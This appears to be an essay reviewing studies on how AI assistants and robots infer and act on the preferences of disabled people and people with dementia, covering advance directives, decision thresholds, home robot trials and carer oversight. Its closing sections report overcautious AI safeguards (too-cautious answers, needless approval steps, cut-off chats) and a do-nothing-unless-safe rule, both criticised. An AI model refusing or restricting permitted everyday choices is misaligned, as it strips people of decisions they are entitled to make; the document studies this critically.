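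In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin supposed that Margo, who has dementia, had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed the condition. She then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin argued that doctors should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he thought the last one she formed still had authority.

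Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should treat Margo. She argued that many people don't live by the kind of overall plan Dworkin described, and that people who sign an advance directive may know little about what dementia will be like for them. Margo might have expected to be miserable and turned out to be content. Dresser also questioned whether Margo is still the same person, in the sense that matters, as the woman who signed the directive. The Margo who would die without treatment enjoys her life and gains nothing from following a principle she can't remember holding.

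Agnieszka Jaworska has since challenged an assumption behind Dworkin's argument. She argues that many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not merely want them, even when they need help to act on those values. If so, what they say now is more than a passing inclination, and a proxy can't set it aside just because it conflicts with an older document.

The same conflict occurs in small matters. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian with dementia reaches for her neighbour's sausage every Friday. A choice test would rank sausage first, while a language model trained on her letters would predict that she doesn't eat meat. The test would be accurate about what she wants now and the model about her earlier convictions, but more data would not show which should count. Designers of personalised predictors aim at what the person wanted when last autonomous, so these systems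 follow Dworkin's view by default, although Earp and colleagues do say that doctors should ask about present attitudes as well. A system that learns only from recent choices also settles the question by default, but follows Dresser's view.

Wishes can also change without dementia. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. This weakens Dworkin's case somewhat, since the last view a person recorded may not be the last one they held. It does not show that people should lose the protection of a settled conviction, repeated over decades, when they fall ill. The survey of 6,000 people suggests a further danger, because many respondents set aside the patient's earlier wish for treatment. Neither the patient's past wishes nor any present ones explain that, but the respondents'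 own beliefs about life with dementia might.

### When there is no record to learn from

A woman with PIMD has never written an email or answered a survey. Each data source that the predictors use fails in her case for a different reason.

A population survey includes only people who could answer its questions. A program could match a 40-year-old Catholic woman who could not answer them with women of the same age and religion from her town, but her religion is probably her parents', and those women have lived very different lives from hers. The records about her are care plans, school reports and her mother's emails, all written by other people. A language model trained on them would learn those people's view of her, as the programs trained on carers' labels did.

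Nobody can measure how often a predictor is wrong about someone who has never been able to say what she would choose, because researchers test predictors against the stated choices of people with capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues find the same problem with children who will never gain capacity. No adult with capacity was ever in their position, so nobody can report what such a child would have wanted. They conclude that predicted future preferences should have no formal role for these children, and that decisions should be based on the child's best interests, with some weight given to what the child seems to want now. Their reasons apply equally to adults who have never had capacity.

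*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such tools in best-interests decisions as well. This is most defensible when the tool predicts something that people can later observe. A program might estimate how likely the woman is to pull out a feeding tube, or how long people with similar disabilities take to settle after a move. Staff can compare these estimates with what happens, but they cannot check a prediction that she would want the tube in the same way.

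Choice tests may be the best evidence there is, even though they can't show whether she wants to move. If she avoids loud rooms, that counts in favour of the quieter of two homes, whether her proxy is judging her best interests or interpreting her will and preferences.

### What parents know, and where they may differ

One or two relatives may know most of what anyone knows about a person who cannot easily express preferences. In *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 parents from 13 families in the United States. Their adult children, aged 20 to 46, had intellectual and developmental disabilities and were preparing to live more independently. Seven of the 13 adult children had difficulty speaking, and six could read only a little.

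The parents described knowledge that would not be in a database used for prediction. One said her daughter doesn't ask for what she needs but sits and waits for somebody to notice. Another told a new support worker that her son was left-handed, but the worker took six months to act on it. Tyshka and colleagues recommend that assistive technology record routines, ways of communicating and signs of difficulty before the move, while parents are there to explain them.

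Such a record would preserve parents' mistakes as well. One parent laughed that she had no idea her son could cook a pizza in the oven until he did it. If she had set up his assistant the week before, she might have listed the oven as something he couldn't use. Parents also admitted taking over when they were in a hurry, and some struggled with their own preferences about how to do things. A program that watched them could record the parents' choices as their child's preferences.

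Parents and children may also want different things for good reasons. One man decided to stop taking his medicine, and a check-up then found dangerously abnormal results. His family now watch him take it every day. That is a reasonable judgement about his interests, but the instruction "make sure he takes it" doesn't record why he stopped. He may have disliked the taste or felt ill afterwards. One mother wanted a floor sensor to show when her son gets out of bed, although many interviewees thought technology should not be used in bedrooms. Her son might welcome the sensor, or he might want to get up at night without anyone knowing. Most of the parents saw learning new skills as the goal, but some of their children may prefer that somebody else does the laundry.

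The study can't show how often such differences occur, because the researchers interviewed only the parents. In a follow-up, researchers could ask parents and their adult children the same questions separately, using pictures and Talking Mats with those adult children who find speaking or reading hard. They could first ask whether the adult children want to move at all, since several parents said they were planning the move because they would not always be there themselves.

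## How should a system act on an uncertain reading, and check it afterwards?

A carer who isn't sure whether a man wants his window open can open it, ask him again or leave it shut. A computer has the same three options. Its choice should depend on how likely its reading is to be right and how bad a mistake would be for him.

### Act, ask or leave things alone

Suppose the voice assistant in the man's room is 70% sure that he wants the window open. Opening it is worth 1 if he wants that and costs 4 if he doesn't, because he may lie in the cold until morning. Leaving it shut counts as 0. The expected value of opening it is

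0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

so the assistant should leave it shut, even though he probably wants it open. With these stakes, it should open the window only when it is more than 80% sure.

Now suppose the assistant can ask one more question, and his answer is right 80% of the time. There is a 56% chance that he wants the window open and says yes (0.7 × 0.8), and a 6% chance that he doesn't want it open but says yes anyway (0.3 × 0.2). If the assistant opens the window only after a yes, the expected value is

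0.56 × 1 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.32

Asking is therefore the best option as long as the effort of answering counts for less than 0.32. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the assistant's estimate to 90%, and a no lowers it to 37%. After a yes, a second question would add only about 0.13, so it may not be worth his effort. After a no, a single further question would be useless, because even a yes would only bring the estimate back to 70%.

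The level of certainty required changes with the stakes:

| Action | Value if wanted | Cost if unwanted | Cost of not acting if he wanted it | Act when more than this sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music that he can stop with one press | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Open the window on a very hot night | 1 | 4 | 2 | 57% |
| Open the window on an ordinary night | 1 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Delete his old photographs | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |

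Making an action easy to undo can therefore help as much as getting a clearer answer. Doing nothing can also do harm. On the hot night, at 70% sure, leaving the window shut has an expected value of −1.4, which is worse than opening it. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a proposed rule that allows an AI system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the person's preferences turn out to be. Under such a rule, the system would often do nothing, which wouldn't help a man who is too hot and can't say so.

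Someone has to choose these numbers, and a carer who fears blame might weight a mistake at 19 instead of 4, which raises the threshold to 95%. The person may also dislike having a machine act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people from a general online pool which of three AI advisers they would use for various tasks. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were imaginary, but the difference suggests that a system with a good guess about what someone wants may still lack their permission to act on it.

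### What another question costs

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, compared three ways of asking ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their views on its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced its actions. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. A questionnaire took just over four minutes on average, and free comments just over six. The study did not test a method that picks only the most informative pairs, which would have needed fewer comparisons.

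A language model turned the free comments into rules, such as keeping further away when approaching the person. It produced ten versions of the rules, and a second model checked them for faults, such as a rule with no outcome. If every version had a fault, the system stopped and asked for human review. Stopping there is a sensible use of "leave things alone", but the second model checked only the form of the rules, so it would pass a clear rule based on a misunderstanding. The participants could catch such mistakes because they reviewed the rules themselves, and they mostly thought the settings suited them. All ten participants could speak or type, and Shankar and colleagues warn that errors could spread through the system if someone used a more limited communication aid.

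Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built the cost of answering into a feeding robot's decisions. The robot has six ways of spearing a piece of food and estimates how likely each is to work, with a margin of error. It asks the user for help when

highest plausible success of the second-best way − lowest plausible success of the best way > *w* × predicted effort of answering

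The left side is large when the robot could easily be wrong about which way is best. The weight *w* sets how much the user's effort counts.

To predict that effort, the researchers put a robot's questions to 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 other people. The first two groups together reported slightly more effort than the third (0.40 compared with 0.36). In simulations, this small difference had a large effect. With effort data from the 89 people, the robot asked about 87% of foods and succeeded 67% of the time on average. With data from the first two groups, it asked about 33% of foods and succeeded 34% of the time, barely better than the 29% it achieved without asking. A rule meant to spare disabled people effort could therefore give them much worse service. Letting each user set *w* would at least leave that trade-off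 to them.

The researchers also tried the robot with 19 people, one of whom had a disability (multiple sclerosis). It asked mainly about banana slices, which are soft and hard to pick up. It succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and it increased users' workload 47% less than one that always asked. The user with multiple sclerosis reported little effort with any version, perhaps because asking for help was already part of daily life. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed the user's answer was always best. The robot also asked how to pick up the banana, not whether the person wanted it.

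### Robots in people's homes

Home trials of robots with disabled users have usually included only one or two people. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day trial with a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. He wore fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm, which picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists. He used these signals to steer a robot through 11 tasks, including drinking from a cup, wiping his face and photographing his aquarium. Each task took between two and 13 minutes.

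The software treated any reading with less than 75% confidence as "rest". It sent a command only if at least six of the last 11 readings agreed, which took up to about half a second. Averaging and combining the readings this way cut false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% for his left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% for his right.

The man chose what to do with the robot, using signals the system had learned to read. The robot could also plan a route to another room, but it drove along the route only while he kept signalling. If he signalled a turn that conflicted with the plan, his signal took priority. This is safer than the assistant that opens the window unless the man objects, because the robot stops when the signals stop, but continuous signalling takes more effort. A researcher also stayed nearby in case the robot needed stopping.

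*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot whose users can change its behaviour by making requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into one of a limited set of changes, and the software checks that the change is safe. Two people ate six meals with the robot at home in a five-day trial. One wanted the arm to move away after each bite so that they could see their companion. The other designed a signal that involved holding their mouth open for longer, because talking at the table would have set off the usual one. Both said the robot gave them more control than their human carer did, but they were also co-authors of the study, so they knew the robot well and had a stake in its success.

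In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had six people with motor impairments feed themselves with a robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. In a second study, one man ate ten meals with it at home over five days. Things often went wrong, but users could overcome many of the problems by adjusting the robot or taking over from it. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes another home trial, in which a man with limited mobility used a four-legged robot to fetch an apple, microwave food and plug in his wheelchair. He needed a little practice before most of the tasks.

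These trials support giving users control, but they depended on people who could notice and correct mistakes. Yang's participant could also give the robot spoken commands. None of the trials shows what would happen if a robot misread someone who had no other way to object.

### One evening's music and lighting

For someone who can't correct a system in words, the checks have to be part of the routine. Suppose a woman who doesn't speak can press either of two large switches, one on each side of her chair. Staff want an assistant to find out what music she wants in the evening and whether she wants the main light on or off.

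They first check that she can use the switches that evening. They could set one switch to turn on something they already know she likes, such as a fan, and the other to do nothing, then swap the two. This check is worth repeating because a person's control can vary. In Yang's trial, the man missed several prompts after a sleepless night, and the researchers typically retrained the software twice a day. The trial also supports starting with few signals. Accuracy for his right hand was about 77% with five gestures and 98% with three, although a correct guess is also more likely with fewer gestures.

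The assistant then plays a few seconds of two kinds of music and lets her choose. On some evenings, one of the switches should bring silence, so that she can refuse music altogether. In *A Technology-Aided Program to Help People With Intellectual and Multiple Disabilities*, Lancioni, Alberti and colleagues gave seven adults without functional speech a similar choice between two singers, comedians or cartoons. They used a touch screen adapted to respond to heavy, prolonged or repeated touches as well. All but one of them had started nothing correctly without help on an ordinary screen, but with the adapted screen they started their selections correctly on their own almost every time. This shows that they could operate the screen, but not that they preferred the entertainment to silence, because they had no way to refuse both options.

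Next, the assistant repeats the choice with the sides swapped, or with the wording reversed for someone who answers spoken questions. Swapping sides guards against side bias, but a second round hardly changed the rankings in the earlier comparison with seven people. So the assistant could swap the sides from one evening to the next and repeat the choice on the same evening only when a mistake would matter.

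If her presses are as reliable as those in the tea example, one press makes the assistant 80% sure. If a correct action is worth 1 and a mistake is worth −1, starting music she can stop has an expected value of 0.6, so one press is enough. A mistake about turning off the main light might be worth −4, perhaps because the dark frightens her and she may not find the switch. The expected value is then 0, so one press isn't enough. If she makes the same choice again with the sides swapped, the assistant is 94% sure, and the expected value of turning off the light rises to 0.7.

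Even then, the system should start with a change that is easy to undo, such as two minutes of quiet music or a slightly dimmer light. This advice rests on the arithmetic, since none of the robot trials compared reversible changes with lasting ones. The system should try the change for a length of time that suits the person. Lancioni and colleagues played two-minute clips to six of their participants but one-minute clips to a woman called Lilah, whose attention tended to fade after a minute.

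The assistant then checks whether she keeps the music on. On some evenings, the music could play until she presses a switch to stop it, and on others it could stop after two minutes unless she presses to continue. If she presses to continue and rarely presses to stop, she probably wants the music. If she never presses under either rule, staff should go back to checking the switches. The earlier study with one switch and two options supports alternating the rules. A press to continue also works like a small reinforcer test.

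Finally, staff repeat the test, perhaps once a month, because preferences for leisure items can change a lot within a year. People can also want different things at different times of day. Some of the care recipients Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said that how they wanted to control a robot would depend on their energy. The home trials can't show how often a system should check, because even the longest lasted only 12 days. They also didn't test these six steps together, so the only evidence for the procedure is separate evidence for its parts.

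### Checks that can fail separately

Repeating a question corrects random mistakes, but not a fault that affects every answer. Suppose the woman's presses are wrong 20% of the time. Half of these mistakes happen because her switches are misplaced on one evening in ten, which makes every press that evening wrong. The other half are random. If she presses the same way twice in one evening, the assistant should be 86% sure, not the 94% it would calculate if it treated all mistakes as independent. However many times it asks in an evening, the majority answer will be right on at most 90% of evenings.

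A second channel with different faults is a better check. The assistant could compare her presses with how long she leaves the music on, or with her facial expression. If the second channel is also right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, two matching results make the assistant 94% sure, and three matching results from such channels would make it 98% sure.

But one carer can influence all three channels. Suppose a carer believes that the woman loves jazz. He puts jazz on the menu, moves the switch closer when it is playing, and describes her expression as happy. If all three channels follow his belief, and he is right 80% of the time, three matching results make it only 80% likely that she wants jazz. The assistant would calculate 98% if it treated the channels as independent.

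Some systems give carers this influence by design. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults, from doctors to neighbours, teach tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot for dementia care that lets carers select the material and guide how the robot adapts to each person. The carers may choose well, and their oversight can prevent harm. But because they influence the robot's choices, a match between those choices and their opinions is not evidence that they are right.

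Staff can keep the sources of evidence independent without excluding the carer. Someone who doesn't know the woman's supposed favourite could position the switches. Another person could judge her expression from a silent video, without knowing what was playing. The assistant could choose the order of the music at random after the carer has left the room. If her preference for jazz disappears whenever this carer is away, he may have been influencing the result, or she may enjoy jazz more in his company.

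### A menu that narrows itself

A system that learns from a person's choices also decides which options they get. Suppose a woman's assistant starts with one ticket for jazz and one for folk. Each evening, it draws a ticket at random, plays that kind of music and puts the ticket back. If she doesn't stop the music, it adds another ticket of the same kind. She likes both equally and never stops either. After a few hundred evenings, the share with jazz is equally likely to be anything from almost none to almost all. There is a 50% chance that one kind has filled at least three-quarters of the evenings, which would look like a strong preference in the records.

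The assistant may eventually make that preference real. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which, after choosing between options, people valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. The paper also cites evidence that recommender systems narrow what people see and choose without making them more satisfied. If the woman grows to like jazz because the assistant keeps playing it, a later test could correctly find that she prefers jazz but wouldn't show why.

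Such a change isn't always bad, especially for someone who has had few chances to form preferences. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence what people want, and proposes limits on that influence. Designers would compare the preferences a person is expected to have when using the system with those expected under some baseline, such as very little intervention. They would then cap the difference at each step and in total over time.

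For the woman, staff could offer jazz and folk equally often before installing the assistant, then repeat the test six months later. If she chose jazz 50% of the time at first and 70% the second time, her preference would have shifted by 20 percentage points. Staff couldn't tell how much of this the assistant had caused, because her tastes might have changed anyway. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its proposed limits on people.

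It also argues that a less certain system should do more to keep a person's options open. The assistant could do this by setting aside some evenings for music it rarely plays. If it regularly offers two of ten kinds of music, offering one of the other eight every fifth evening would cover them all in 40 evenings. She would hear some music she dislikes, but she can stop it. The assistant should record what it offered as well as what she chose.

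### When carers and users disagree about control

Asking a relative to approve a decision takes it away from the person, even though it may seem like the safest response to uncertainty. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment used generative AI, mostly for health information, reminders, memory exercises and company. They interviewed 31 of these people and relied on doctors or relatives for information about the other 14. They identified five kinds of safeguard.

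| Safeguard | Example | What some users disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI says | It listed possible causes of dizziness and suggested seeing a doctor | Answers too cautious for everyday questions |
| Involving another person | A man could not change a reminder time without a second person's face scan | Losing decisions they could make themselves |
| Encouraging the user to think | It asked a man whether he had opened a certain drawer instead of telling him where his medicine was | Too many questions when they were tired |
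| Limiting the relationship with the AI | It ended long chats and suggested doing something else | Being sent to other people when talking to the AI was easier |
| Explaining risks and permissions | It warned users that it was recording them | Warnings they did not understand |

Carers generally valued safety, predictability and oversight. One doctor liked having doctors involved because they were accountable. But almost all the users with mild impairment said the safeguards conflicted with their independence. One man objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another user said the extra steps made tasks harder than they had been without help.

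The complaints largely disappeared among people with severe impairment, but carers spoke for all 11 people in this group in the interviews. One carer said, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn that such compliance doesn't show that the safeguards suited her. She may have accepted them, used the AI less often or been unable to express an objection. Some people probably welcomed the limits. A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about getting so little information, but it was now right for him. The study can't show how common either reaction was, because it relied on people's memories and did not observe them using the systems.

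The act, ask or wait calculation is one way to reduce these conflicts. Changing a reminder for a television programme is easy to undo, so the user could do it alone. Changing the time of a medicine could do serious harm, so requiring a second person's approval may be justified. Meng and colleagues suggest letting users mark the decisions they consider their own and say when they want a carer involved. They also suggest relaxing oversight for people who consistently make sound low-stakes decisions.

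They also propose that a system adjust its safeguards using signs such as how long someone takes to respond. This could work badly for people with motor impairments, because a system that couldn't tell confusion from slow movement might take decisions away from someone who had understood at once.
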